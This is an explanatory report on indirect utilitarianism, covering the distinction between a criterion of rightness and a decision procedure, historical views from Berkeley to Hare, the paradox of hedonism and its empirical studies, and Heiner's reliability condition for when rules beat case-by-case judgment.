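# Indirect utilitarianism: pursuing the good through rules and proxy goals, and the cases where they conflict with it

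## What indirect utilitarianism says

Indirect utilitarians judge what people do by its effect on well-being, as other utilitarians do, but they deny that people should try to meet this standard directly, choice by choice. They think someone who keeps promises, tells the truth and looks after friends, without asking each time whether this serves the world at large, will usually do more good than someone who does ask.

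Utilitarianism is a family of theories that base morality on everyone's total well-being, counting a benefit of a given size the same whoever gets it. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who gave the tradition its classic statements between 1789 and 1874, took well-being to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain. Many later utilitarians define well-being differently, but the disagreement makes little difference here. All utilitarians treat the total well-being of everyone affected as the end that everything else in morality serves.

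The simplest form of utilitarianism is act utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if and only if no available act would produce more well-being. Eggleston (2014) explains in *Act utilitarianism* that the theory counts every creature's well-being, including that of people not yet born, and nothing else. Whether an act breaks the law or betrays a friend affects its rightness only through the good or harm that results.

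### A standard and a way of deciding

Suppose Nora has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday morning. On Friday night a food bank rings to say that it has lost its driver, and Nora correctly judges that she would do slightly more good there, even after subtracting the neighbour's annoyance and the damage to her own reputation. By the act-utilitarian standard she ought to drive the van, and keeping her promise would be wrong. W. D. Ross, a British critic of utilitarianism, put numbers on this kind of case in 1930. Keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom no promise was made. Act utilitarianism requires breaking the promise, but Ross thought that only a much larger gap could justify doing so.

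That verdict doesn't settle how Nora should be thinking on Friday night, or whether she should be comparing totals at all. Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. The criterion is an account of what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. The procedure is the way of thinking a person actually uses to decide what to do. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, describes a decision procedure as a belief about how best to make moral decisions together with a disposition to choose in that way, which makes it closer to a settled habit than to a formula.

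Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction against a group of then-popular arguments that act utilitarianism was unworkable. The Polish version of his argument, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), sorts them into weaker, stronger and generalised forms. The weaker form holds that weighing consequences takes time people do not have. Someone who sits down to compare the merits of saving and not saving a drowning man has in effect decided against saving him. The stronger form alleges an infinite regress. An agent choosing between A and B must calculate, but calculating is itself an act, C, which the agent could do or leave undone. Deciding whether to do C requires a further calculation, D, and so on without limit.

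In the generalised form, we consider what would happen if everyone reasoned like an act utilitarian. Bales uses an example from Richard Brandt, an American philosopher. During a war, the British government asks households to save gas and electricity and heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. A Frenchman living in England reasons that nearly everyone will comply, that a few warm rooms will not affect the war, and that he should therefore heat his to 70°F. If everyone in the country reasons this way, Britain will lose the war.

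Bales replies that all of these arguments count against one decision procedure, estimating and comparing the consequences of each option, but not against utilitarianism's criterion of right action. The right acts could be the ones that produce the most well-being even if estimating consequences is a hopeless way of finding them. Similarly, anyone in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether a jump would be fatal would die in the fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are no help in dealing with the world.

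Bales admits that the analogy is imperfect. Newton's laws do not prescribe actions, whereas a theory of right action seems to do so, and J. J. C. Smart, the best-known act utilitarian of the period, had presented the theory as a method for deciding. Bales answers that if earlier defenders conflated the criterion of right action with a decision procedure, later ones need not repeat the mistake. A criterion can still guide people indirectly, since they can use it to work out what to look for and to measure how well their working rules perform. Bales also concedes that if the Frenchman's warm room satisfies the criterion itself, then the theory has a serious flaw that no change of decision procedure will remove.

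Calculating the consequences of each choice can lead to a worse outcome even when nobody is in a hurry. Hooker imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the journey to work. The difference between them is probably small, and each day spent on research means an extra 45 minutes of walking. Three months of research (about 60 working days) would add 45 hours of walking, far more than the better bicycle could be worth. People who calculate may also be ignorant of the consequences, hurried or biased in their own favour, and it would be alarming to live among people who would steal or lie whenever they calculated that it was for the best. For such reasons, Hooker reports, nearly all consequentialists (the wider group who judge by consequences of whatever kind) reject case-by-case calculation as an everyday procedure.

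### The two claims, and why they amount to more than handy tips

Eggleston defines indirect utilitarianism by two claims. The first is that act utilitarianism is the correct criterion of rightness. The second is that the ideal decision procedure for any given person is the one that would produce the most well-being overall if that person had and used it. Eggleston thinks that for most people this is probably some version of common-sense morality, with real weight on honesty, promises, love and friendship. These are secondary aims, meaning rules, goals, motives or habits that a person adopts, or would do well to adopt, because having them serves the end of maximizing well-being.

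Indirect utilitarianism leaves open which rules and secondary aims should guide a person's thinking. That is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one person to the next. Someone with unusual foresight and no self-serving bias might do the most good by calculating consequences often, in which case indirect utilitarianism would recommend it.

Indirect utilitarians also differ on what makes a rule or procedure best. The *Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy*, in an entry reproduced in BLTC Research's *Indirect Utilitarianism*, describes the view as holding that people are more likely to act rightly if they develop good attitudes, habits and principles. Bales likewise proposes to judge working rules by whether accepting them increases the number of right acts. Eggleston's test is total well-being, and the two tests can disagree. Suppose one procedure picks the best act in 99 choices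 out of 100 but loses 1,000 units of well-being in the remaining one, while another misses the best act 20 times and loses one unit each time. The first yields more right acts, but the second yields 980 more units of well-being. An act utilitarian who cares about the end should prefer the procedure that does more good, so Eggleston's test is the better one.

The recommended procedure is more than act utilitarianism with some advice attached. Eggleston compares reading it that way to a shopper who wants the most delicious tomato and so goes by colour, weight, firmness and smell. The shopper cares only about taste and will ignore the colour on learning that some greenish variety is sweeter. If Nora treated honesty like this, she would lie without a qualm whenever she became convinced that a lie would do more good. But bias and ignorance distort her convictions about consequences. Treating honesty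 as a tip helps her when she has no opinion about a case, but it doesn't protect her when she has a confident and mistaken one.

In the decision procedure Eggleston describes, a person values honesty, promises and friendship for their own sakes, even though they matter only as means by the act-utilitarian criterion. She may think of certain rules as binding, or have a firm disposition that she never puts into words. Either way, she would feel guilty at the prospect of breaking faith, even if she were convinced that doing so would be for the best. Eggleston calls this kind of decision procedure conscience. The two claims do not settle whether people can value something in this way while believing that only well-being matters in the end, which is a question of psychology as much as of logic.

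### Two uses of the name, and four views

Philosophers use "indirect utilitarianism" in two senses. In Eggleston's sense, the rightness of an act depends directly on well-being, but people pursue well-being indirectly, for example by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) notes that writers often use "indirect consequentialism" for this same combination of judging acts by their consequences while using rules to decide what to do. Others use "indirect utilitarianism" for theories on which rightness itself depends only indirectly on well-being. The main example is rule utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. This report always uses the term in Eggleston's sense.

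The table sets out four positions that readers easily confuse.

| View | What makes an act right | What to think about when acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct act utilitarianism | No available act would produce more well-being | The consequences of each option for everyone |
| Indirect utilitarianism | No available act would produce more well-being | Whatever it does most good for this person to think about: usually honesty, promises, friends and the like |
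| Rule utilitarianism | The rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being permit it | Those rules |
| Motive utilitarianism | It would result from the motives whose general possession would produce the most well-being | Whatever those motives make a person care about |

Direct and indirect utilitarians give the same account of rightness, so anyone who rejects act utilitarianism for its verdicts has the same objection to both. Eggleston lists this among the main criticisms of the indirect view. If Ross is right that one extra unit of good cannot justify breaking a promise, the objection stands even if Nora should have the sort of conscience that would lead her to keep it.

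Indirect and rule utilitarians, by contrast, may live in much the same way. Two neighbours could keep the same promises, feel the same guilt and teach their children the same rules, and disagree only about whether following those rules was sometimes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that rule consequentialists usually ask which rules it would be best for a whole society to accept, while act consequentialists ask which rules it would be best for an individual to accept, and that answer may vary from person to person. In practice, act consequentialists mostly ignore this variation and recommend the common rules.

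The table gives Eggleston's version of motive utilitarianism, which tests acts. Adams (1976) introduced the theory in *Motive Utilitarianism* as a test of motives, on which one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. Adams contrasts Martha, who wants above all to maximize utility, with Mary, who has always had strong interests of her own. Martha always does the best act open to her. Those acts include many failed attempts to acquire livelier interests, which she sees would make her and her friends happier. Mary's motives do more good than Martha's, and by Adams's standard that is a reason to think that Martha has lived less well, although she never acted wrongly. Because Adams's theory evaluates motives and not the rightness of acts, a person can hold it together with act utilitarianism, and that combination comes very close to indirect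 utilitarianism.

### From Berkeley to Hare

The idea is much older than the terms. In *Passive Obedience* (1712), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley asked how people could best serve the well-being of mankind, which he took to be God's purpose for them. He considered whether each person should judge, on every occasion, what would most help the public good, or whether everyone should observe fixed rules that help it when generally followed. He rejected case-by-case judgment for two reasons. First, good people would often not know what to do, because no one can work out all the consequences of an act, and trying would take too long to be useful. Second, people could not assess each other's conduct, because if each person's only rule is their own opinion about the public good, an onlooker can never tell whether a given perjury was a crime or a duty.

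Berkeley concluded that "the Rule is framed with respect to the Good of Mankind", but that conduct must follow the rule. He held that a person who keeps the rule never does wrong, whatever the result, so his view is closer to rule utilitarianism than to indirect utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him arguably the first rule consequentialist.

In 1861, Mill treated everyday moral rules as secondary principles beneath the principle of utility. Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that universal happiness could be the ultimate standard even if universal benevolence was not always the best motive. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) gave the two-part view its best-known modern form by separating an everyday, intuitive level of moral thinking from a critical one. Mill and Sidgwick did not have the table's categories to choose from. The label "act-utilitarianism"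 seems to have entered print only in 1959, and scholars still disagree about how to classify some of the earlier writers. For example, Sidgwick's pupil G. E. Moore has been classified as both an act consequentialist and a rule consequentialist.

### When the secondary aim and the end come apart

Nora's Saturday is a divergence case, one in which keeping a secondary aim would bring about less good than breaking it. Defenders of the indirect view accept that such cases happen, because a rule simple enough to learn and firm enough to trust will sometimes point to the wrong act. They claim only that people who hold to such a rule do more good over a lifetime than people who calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the resulting problem abstractly. If the best decision procedure for someone leads them to do *x*, but the act with the best consequences is *y*, then a theory that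 applies the test of consequences to everything tells them both to use the procedure and not to do what it picks out.

Many divergence cases go unnoticed and so present no dilemma. The hard cases are those that the agent recognises, or thinks she does. If Nora is convinced that the food bank would gain more but keeps her promise to her neighbour anyway, she knowingly does what her own criterion condemns. If she goes to the food bank, she seems to have treated promises only as rules of thumb all along, and she risks losing the benefits of being someone who keeps them. Berkeley recognised the second problem. He wrote that to lay down rules and then allow people to break them whenever the public good seems to require it is "in effect to leave every one to be guided by his own Judgment".

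Berkeley also addressed what he took to be the most plausible objection to his doctrine, that because the rules exist for the public good, an honest person should be free to set one aside where it plainly defeats that good. He replied that a rule binds because God has decreed it, and its usefulness only shows us what God decreed. He observed that if a prince on whose life a kingdom depended fell from a precipice, the law of gravitation would not be suspended to save him. His sermon is just as strict about politics, forbidding resistance to the supreme power in every circumstance, even if obedience ruins one's family, friends and country. A utilitarian who does not think that God issued the rules needs some other reason to keep a rule when following it does such harm, or else an account of when to stop following it.

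## The paradox of hedonism: does aiming at happiness prevent it?

The paradox of hedonism is the idea that people who aim at their own pleasure or happiness get less of it than people who care about other things. It is the most familiar example of a good that seems easier to get without aiming at it, so it is a natural place to look for support for indirect utilitarianism. Hedonism here means the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*, Sidgwick coined the phrase, but the idea is older.

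Philosophers have made at least three separate claims under the name "paradox of hedonism." Joseph Butler argued in 1726 that pleasure comes from getting things we want for their own sake, so someone who wanted only pleasure would have nothing to take pleasure in. Mill and Sidgwick made the psychological claim that watching our own pleasure and straining after it spoils it. Michael Stocker argued in 1976 that anyone who wants love and friendship only as a means to pleasure cannot have them. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and experiments that support Mill's claim do not support Butler's.

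### Butler: nothing to take pleasure in

In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*, Butler distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, curiosity, ambition and compassion. He thought happiness consists in satisfying the particular passions. A hungry person enjoys a meal because she wanted food, and a curious one enjoys an answer because she wanted to know. Without those desires, self-love has "absolutely nothing at all to employ itself about".

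If this is right, a person who wants only happiness cannot be happy. But nearly everyone wants other things too, and Butler's argument does not show that also wanting happiness does any harm. A chess lover who also wants to be happy may, for example, play more chess.

The premise that pleasure comes only from satisfying desires for other things is also too strong. Sidgwick pointed out that many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell arrive without any earlier desire for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can feel good about feeling good, as when someone is glad to be relaxed.

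Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, tries to repair the argument. He first drops the requirement that a desire actually be satisfied, because a false belief can please us too. Al Gore, for example, may have been briefly happy in 2000 because he believed he had won the presidential election. Dietz therefore proposes that a person is pleased only if, and because, she wants something for its own sake and believes it to be the case. He adds that a rational person will believe something only on evidence that it is true whether or not she comes to believe it.

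Suppose that Ivo is rational, knows his own mind, and has never wanted anything for its own sake except pleasure. To be pleased, he must believe that he is getting the one thing he wants, which means believing that he has some pleasure at some point in his life. He has had none so far, so he has no grounds for this belief from memory. If he believes on Monday that he is pleased on Monday, that belief is true only because he holds it, and a rational person does not form beliefs on that basis. If he believes on Monday that he will be pleased on Tuesday, his pleasure on Tuesday will depend on another belief, about Monday, Wednesday or some other day. If these beliefs support one another in a circle, they are again true only because he holds them. If each belief rests on a later one, the series stops when Ivo dies, and the last belief has no support. So Ivo never has grounds for the belief that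 would please him, and he never feels pleasure.

Dietz compares Ivo's position with a puzzle by the philosopher Peter Cave about a patient, Miranda, who will recover only if she believes that she will. Once she learns that her pill is a placebo, she has no independent reason to believe she will recover. Ivo would not have this problem if he also had an ordinary desire, such as a desire to run. He could then go for a run, notice that he was running, and be pleased.

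Dietz accepts that some readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false. They have a good case, because someone who slides into a warm bath seems to feel pleasure whatever he wanted beforehand. Dietz could answer that anyone who enjoys the bath must want its warmth for its own sake, but then nobody who has enjoyed a bath is a pure hedonist and the argument applies to no one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that pleasant surprises need no prior desire, and that an argument about ideally rational agents has little practical use. Dietz suggests that a milder version may hold for real people, since much of our pleasure comes from believing we have got what we wanted.

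### Mill and Sidgwick: watching and straining

Mill came to the paradox through a breakdown at the age of twenty, when he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. In his *Autobiography* he writes that he still believed happiness is the test of all conduct, but came to think that people reach it only by not making it their direct end. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he warned, "and you cease to be so." He thought people should fix their minds on something else, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or an art that they follow for its own sake.

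Sidgwick was more moderate. In *The Methods of Ethics* he held that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant, since the pleasures of a hunt or of study go mainly to people absorbed in the chase or the question. He recommended that people carefully limit how far they consciously aim at happiness, but not that they stop aiming at it. He thought the paradox caused little practical difficulty for someone who knew of the danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar view, and adds that a person who never thought about happiness could reach it only by luck.

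People can also go wrong by misjudging what will make them happy. Sidgwick thought that we imagine future pleasures and pains unreliably, and Dietz cites the philosopher Daniel Haybron for the modern evidence. When people predict how an event will make them feel, they tend to imagine the moment it happens and assume the feeling will last much longer than it does. They may overestimate what a higher salary will do for them and underestimate the effect of a longer commute. This explanation of the paradox differs from Mill's, because a person can make such mistakes without ever checking on her own feelings, and better information would correct them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most plausible explanation.

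### Stocker: goods that are closed to the pleasure-seeker

Stocker argues that love, friendship and fellow feeling are among the greatest sources of pleasure. But someone who does everything for her own pleasure, he argues, never acts for a friend's sake, so she has no friendships and misses the pleasure they bring. Good evidence supports the first claim. Dietz cites a review of happiness research in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt concludes that the strength and number of a person's relationships usually matter more than any other condition.

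Stocker's point is that a friendship cultivated purely as a means to pleasure would not be a real friendship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the hedonist's failure to get the pleasures of friendship as another case of choosing badly, because a well-informed hedonist would cultivate friendships as a means to pleasure. This does not answer Stocker. A better reply is that a hedonist could let herself come to care about her friends for their own sakes, as Peter Railton's "sophisticated hedonist" does. She would then get the pleasure of friendship, but she would no longer want only pleasure.

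### Testing Mill in the laboratory

Mill's claim is the easiest of the three to test, because experimenters can ask people to try to be happy and measure the result. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, played participants Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, chosen because its discords make it neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. Some participants simply listened. The experimenters told others to make themselves feel as happy as possible, to report their happiness from moment to moment on a sliding scale, or to do both. They measured everyone's happiness before and after the music.

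Monitoring lowered happiness, both on a numerical scale and on a drawing of a face that participants adjusted from a frown to a smile. Trying to be happy mainly lowered ratings of mood. Schooler and colleagues called these results preliminary and suggested another explanation. People who tracked their feelings may have reported them more accurately, while the others may have assumed that the music had made them happier.

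In the last week of 1999, the same researchers asked 475 people how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve, and wrote to them again afterwards. Of these, 83% enjoyed the night less than they had expected, by an average of 1.62 points on a 10-point scale. The shortfall was 2.43 points for those who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small one, and 0.9 for those who had planned no celebration.

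These figures are weaker evidence for the paradox than they look. Someone who expects a 9 and gets a 7 is disappointed, but has a better night than someone who expects a 5 and gets a 5. Schooler and colleagues calculated that each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment. Since disappointment is expected enjoyment minus actual enjoyment, people who expected more enjoyed the night slightly more, by 0.18 points for each extra point of expectation. Stronger evidence for the paradox is that, among people with equal expectations, those who planned to spend more time on preparations enjoyed the evening less. This result also has other possible explanations, since the people who prepare most are often the hosts.

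In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) suggested why happiness might differ from other goals. A student who cares a great deal about her grades will be disappointed when they fall short, but her disappointment does not lower them. Someone who cares a great deal about feeling happy will also be disappointed at times, and the disappointment itself makes her less happy. They expected this to happen mostly when things are going well, because people in bad circumstances can blame those circumstances for how they feel.

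In their first study, 59 women from the Denver area rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me." Among women who had been under relatively little stress, those who valued happiness more had a worse balance of good and bad feelings (a standardised coefficient of −0.75), lower life satisfaction (−0.60) and more symptoms of depression (0.59). Among women under heavy stress, the coefficients were all close to zero.

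The second study was an experiment with 70 young women, one of whom was excluded from the analysis because she guessed its purpose. Half of them read a fake newspaper article claiming that happier people are more successful, healthier and more popular. The others read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film, either a happy one of a figure skater winning a gold medal or a sad one about a loving couple and the wife's sudden death. Afterwards the women rated their feelings. They also rated how much they liked two abstract shapes, as a disguised measure of mood.

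During the happy film, the women who had read about happiness had a worse balance of feelings than the others, and they liked the shapes less. Which article the women had read accounted for about 15% of the variation in reported feelings. The sad film produced no significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, the women who had read about happiness rated their disappointment with how they felt during the happy film at 3.06, against 1.71 for the control group. They also said they had tried harder to feel good during both films, though only the happy one left them feeling worse. Mauss and colleagues concluded that the harm comes from judging the result, not from trying.

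This is the best experimental evidence for Mill's claim, but it comes from only 35 women who watched the happy film. The same questionnaire measured disappointment and mood, so the data cannot show that the disappointment came first. The estimated effect through disappointment has a 95% confidence interval from −0.83 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero.

### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

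The questionnaire in the 2011 study, which many later researchers adopted, has a serious flaw. One of its seven statements is "I would like to be happier than I generally am", and unhappy people will naturally agree with it. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) argued that the questionnaire also combines two traits: aspiring to happiness, which means regarding it as a very important goal, and concern about happiness, which means tending to judge how happy one is and to be upset by the answer. Using data from 1,815 people across five samples, they dropped the faulty statement, wrote two new ones and made a separate scale for each trait.

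The table shows how the two traits correlated with a combined measure of life satisfaction, psychological well-being and freedom from depressive symptoms in the three samples that completed the new scales.

| Sample | Concern, same time | Concern, well-being six months later | Aspiring, same time | Aspiring, well-being six months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denver residents (312) | −0.58 | −0.47 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
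| Women in the Berkeley area (159) | −0.43 | −0.40 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Online workers, US and Canada (301) | −0.28 | not measured | 0.05 | not measured |
| Pooled estimate | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

People who worried about their happiness were clearly worse off, while those who only thought it very important were about as well off as anyone else. When Zerwas and colleagues compared people who worried equally, those who aspired more to happiness were somewhat better off.

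The Berkeley women also kept a diary for eight days, describing the best event of each day and how they felt about their own reaction to it. Those with high concern about happiness were more often disappointed with their feelings during these events, and women who felt this disappointment had lower well-being six months later. This is the pattern in daily life that Mauss and colleagues had proposed. But nobody assigned these women to worry about happiness, and the analysis did not track changes in well-being, so they may have worried about happiness because they were already unhappy.

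A much larger Dutch study fits the same distinction. Kuan-Ju Huang analysed survey answers from 8,331 adults, collected from 2019 to 2023, about how important happiness was to them as a guiding principle, which is much closer to aspiring to happiness than to worrying about it. Dolan (2024) reports in *New psychology research untangles the links between valuing happiness and well-being* that people who valued happiness more were more satisfied with their lives and had more positive and fewer negative emotions. When people came to value happiness more, their life satisfaction was unchanged a year later, but their positive and negative emotions had both increased. If Mill were right that making happiness a direct end drives it away, life satisfaction should have fallen.

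Aekyoung Kim and Sam Maglio suggested that trying to be happy uses up the mental energy people need for self-control, which leads them into choices that make them unhappy later. *Unraveling the happiness paradox* (Dolan, 2025) describes their four studies. In a survey of 532 adults, those who sought happiness more reported less self-control. Among 369 other people, those who sought happiness more spent less time ranking things they might buy. In an experiment near a university library, 36 passers-by looked at an advertisement with or without the word "happiness" and then tasted chocolates, and those who had seen the word ate more. In the fourth study, 188 people chose between everyday products and were told to pick either what would make them happier or what most accurately matched their preferences. Those who had chosen for happiness gave up sooner on a set of anagrams.

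The effects in the experiments were small, and the chocolate study is too small to provide strong evidence. The idea that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy is in doubt, since 23 laboratories tried to reproduce a standard version of the effect in 2016, with over 2,000 participants, and found almost no effect. None of the four studies was designed to show that people who sought happiness ended up with less of it.

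### Evidence that trying can work

In 2013 the psychologists Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon published two experiments whose results go against the paradox. In one, people listened to either cheerful music by Aaron Copland or Stravinsky, with or without trying to feel happier. Those who tried to feel happier while listening to the cheerful music ended in the best mood. In the other, people listened to cheerful music over two weeks, and those told to work on their happiness gained more happiness than those who concentrated on the music. The contrast suggests that trying to feel happier failed in the earlier Stravinsky experiment partly because the music did little to lift people's mood.

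That cannot be the whole explanation, because the skating film was cheerful too and the women who had read about happiness still enjoyed it less. The results may differ because Ferguson and Sheldon gave people something to do, while the newspaper article gave its readers a high standard by which to judge themselves. None of the studies described here compared the two directly.

Some people pursue happiness by arranging their lives around things they enjoy, which psychologists call prioritising positivity and measure with statements such as "I structure my day to maximize my happiness." Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, gave this scale and the original valuing-happiness scale to 683 French-speaking Belgians to test whether a 2014 American finding would replicate. People who prioritised positivity were happier, more satisfied and less depressed,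 while people who scored high on valuing happiness tended to be the opposite. The two scales were correlated (0.39), and each pattern became stronger when Hansenne held the other scale constant.

People who plan their days to maximise their happiness are aiming at happiness by any ordinary standard, and they seem to do well. Hansenne cautions that the causation might run the other way, since arranging one's life like this may take some freedom and good spirits.

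The evidence on happiness training is mixed. A research synthesis called *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* lists the idea that pursuing happiness is self-defeating among the doubts about raising happiness, and reports that researchers have discarded most of these doubts. A stricter 2023 review by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn is less encouraging. They looked for large, preregistered experiments, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before collecting data, on the strategies the media most often recommend, such as expressing gratitude, exercising, meditating and spending time in nature. They concluded that several of these strategies lack a strong scientific foundation, but this does not show that the strategies backfire.

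### Limits across countries

The link between valuing happiness and being unhappy does not appear everywhere. In *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, those who valued happiness more had more negative feelings but did no worse on the two other measures of well-being. Hansenne also summarises a comparison of four regions by Brett Ford and colleagues, in which the correlation between valuing happiness and well-being was −0.26 in the United States and −0.11 in Germany, though the German result was not significant. The correlation was 0.31 in Russia and 0.25 in East Asia, so people there who valued happiness more tended to have higher well-being.

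Ford and colleagues thought this was because Russians and East Asians more often look for happiness in the company of others. Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues (2024), in *How to be happy from East to West*, found support for this among 721 people in mainland China. Those who valued happiness more were more likely to define it in social terms, such as spending time with friends and family, and those who defined it that way had higher well-being. A second study, during a Covid-19 lockdown, found the same association among both Chinese and Western participants, so the difference may not be a fixed contrast between cultures.

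In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 61 countries on how satisfied people would ideally like to be. They found that wanting as much happiness as possible is characteristic of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and less so of others. Most experiments on the paradox have involved people from these societies, where the standard for happiness is highest and disappointment is therefore most likely.

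### What is left of the three claims

Butler's claim holds only in a weak form. Many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure, so a person who wanted only pleasure would not have them, but there are probably no such people. Stocker's claim is stronger. No experiment is needed to show that using someone is incompatible with being their friend, and there is good evidence that close relationships matter greatly to happiness. His claim rules out having pleasure as one's only concern, but not choosing a job, a town or a hobby with one's happiness in mind.

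Mill's claim, as he stated it, is too strong. People who value happiness highly are on average no worse off for it, and some ways of pursuing it seem to help. Western samples seem to give fairly good support to a narrower claim, that people who keep judging whether they are as happy as they should be tend to spoil their good moments. This is much closer to Sidgwick's advice to limit how often one consciously aims at happiness. The support is largely correlational, and the main experiment is small enough that a good replication could change this conclusion.

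### From one's own happiness to everybody's

Utilitarians need a further argument to get from the paradox to indirect pursuit, because they aim at the total well-being of everyone. The best-supported mechanism is disappointment, which undermines the pursuit of one's own happiness because it is one of the feelings one was trying to avoid. This mechanism does not extend to the well-being of others, since a doctor's disappointment with her patients' recovery does not make them recover any less. Mauss and colleagues expected the effect to be much less likely for goals that are not feelings.

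Suppose that Amara runs a vaccination programme and constantly worries about whether it is doing enough good. The worry lowers her well-being by 50 units over her career, while the programme raises other people's by 5,000. Her own happiness suffers, as Mill would have predicted, but total well-being is 4,950 units higher than it would have been without her. Mill himself recommended the happiness of others as one of the things to aim at instead of one's own. Aiming at the general good defeats itself only if it does less good overall, and the aimer's own unhappiness is a small part of that total.

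Dietz extends his argument to altruists, but it applies only to a group in which nobody wants anything except pleasure for somebody. If two lovers each want only the other's pleasure, each will be pleased only if they believe the other is. Neither has any independent reason to believe this, so neither feels any pleasure. But if one of them also likes running, that one will enjoy a run, and the other will be pleased. Real utilitarians live among people with plenty of other desires, so the argument does not apply to them.

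Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve its aim achieve it less well than they otherwise would. He thought this could be true of utilitarianism, because people who were always trying to do the most good would have to give up much of what makes life worth living, including friendship and love. Whether they would do less good overall depends on how many of them there are and how much need there is.

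Suppose that in a community of 1,000 people, anyone who becomes wholly impartial loses 30 units of well-being by giving up friendships and attachments. If all 1,000 become impartial, they soon run out of urgent problems and their extra efforts produce only 20 units each, so the total falls by 10,000. If only ten do, large problems remain to be solved and each might produce 500 units for others, so the total rises by 4,700. The first case would show that it is bad for everyone to aim at the good all the time, and the second that it could still be good for a few people to do so. Neither follows from the fact that one person's pursuit of her own happiness may backfire.

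Even if aiming at the general good turned out to be self-defeating, that alone would not refute the criterion of rightness. As Eggleston and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy both argue, a fact about human psychology can tell us how to pursue happiness without showing that happiness is not the thing worth pursuing. Dietz disagrees in part. If his argument is sound, the failure comes from being rational and well-informed, as we would want an ideal person to be, so hedonists cannot blame it on human weakness. In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* (2021), he argues that a similar problem faces theories on which well-being consists in getting what one wants, although he thinks sophisticated versions of both kinds of theory can escape it.

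Error is the explanation of the paradox that applies most directly to the general good. People who misjudge how a salary or a commute will affect their own feelings are unlikely to do better with the feelings of strangers, whom they know less well. But error counts against aiming at the good only if some other way of deciding leads to fewer or less serious mistakes, and someone has to compare the results in terms of well-being to find out.

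## When a fixed rule beats judging each case

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* sets out act utilitarians' argument that judging each case must do more good than following a rule. If each of our acts does more good than any alternative, the total good we do is as large as it can be, so we should apply the test of well-being to each act separately. On this view, rules are only rules of thumb, and people should break them whenever doing so does more good.

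Someone who always picked the best act would do at least as much good as someone who always kept a rule. But a person who judges each case picks the act that seems best to her, and some of the exceptions she makes will be mistakes. Whether she does more good than someone who keeps the rule depends on how often she is wrong, and on how much good her mistakes lose compared with how much her justified exceptions gain.

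### Heiner's reliability condition

In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner turned this comparison into a formula, although he was trying to explain why people behave so predictably and was not writing about ethics. Perfectly informed people who always chose the best option would react to every small change in their circumstances, and so would be hard to predict. Heiner argued that people settle into regular patterns because they often misread their situation. They do better with a small set of actions suited to common situations, even if this leaves out some actions that would help in rare ones.

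Applied to a moral rule, his formula has five terms:

- *p* is the share of cases that are true exceptions, in which breaking the rule would do more good than keeping it.
- *r* is the chance that the person breaks the rule in a true exception.
- *w* is the chance that she breaks it in an ordinary case, where she should keep it.
- *g* is the gain from breaking the rule in a true exception, compared with keeping it.
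- *l* is the loss from breaking it in an ordinary case, compared with keeping it.

Compare this person with someone who always keeps the rule. They differ only when she breaks it. Per case, her right exceptions bring an average gain of *p* × *r* × *g*, and her wrong ones an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *w* × *l*. Allowing herself exceptions pays only if the gain is larger. Dividing both sides by *p*, *w* and *g* gives Heiner's reliability condition:

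*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Langlois (1986) explains in *Coherence and Flexibility* that the left-hand side measures how well a person can tell when to act, and the right-hand side is the minimum reliability she needs before having the option does more good than harm.

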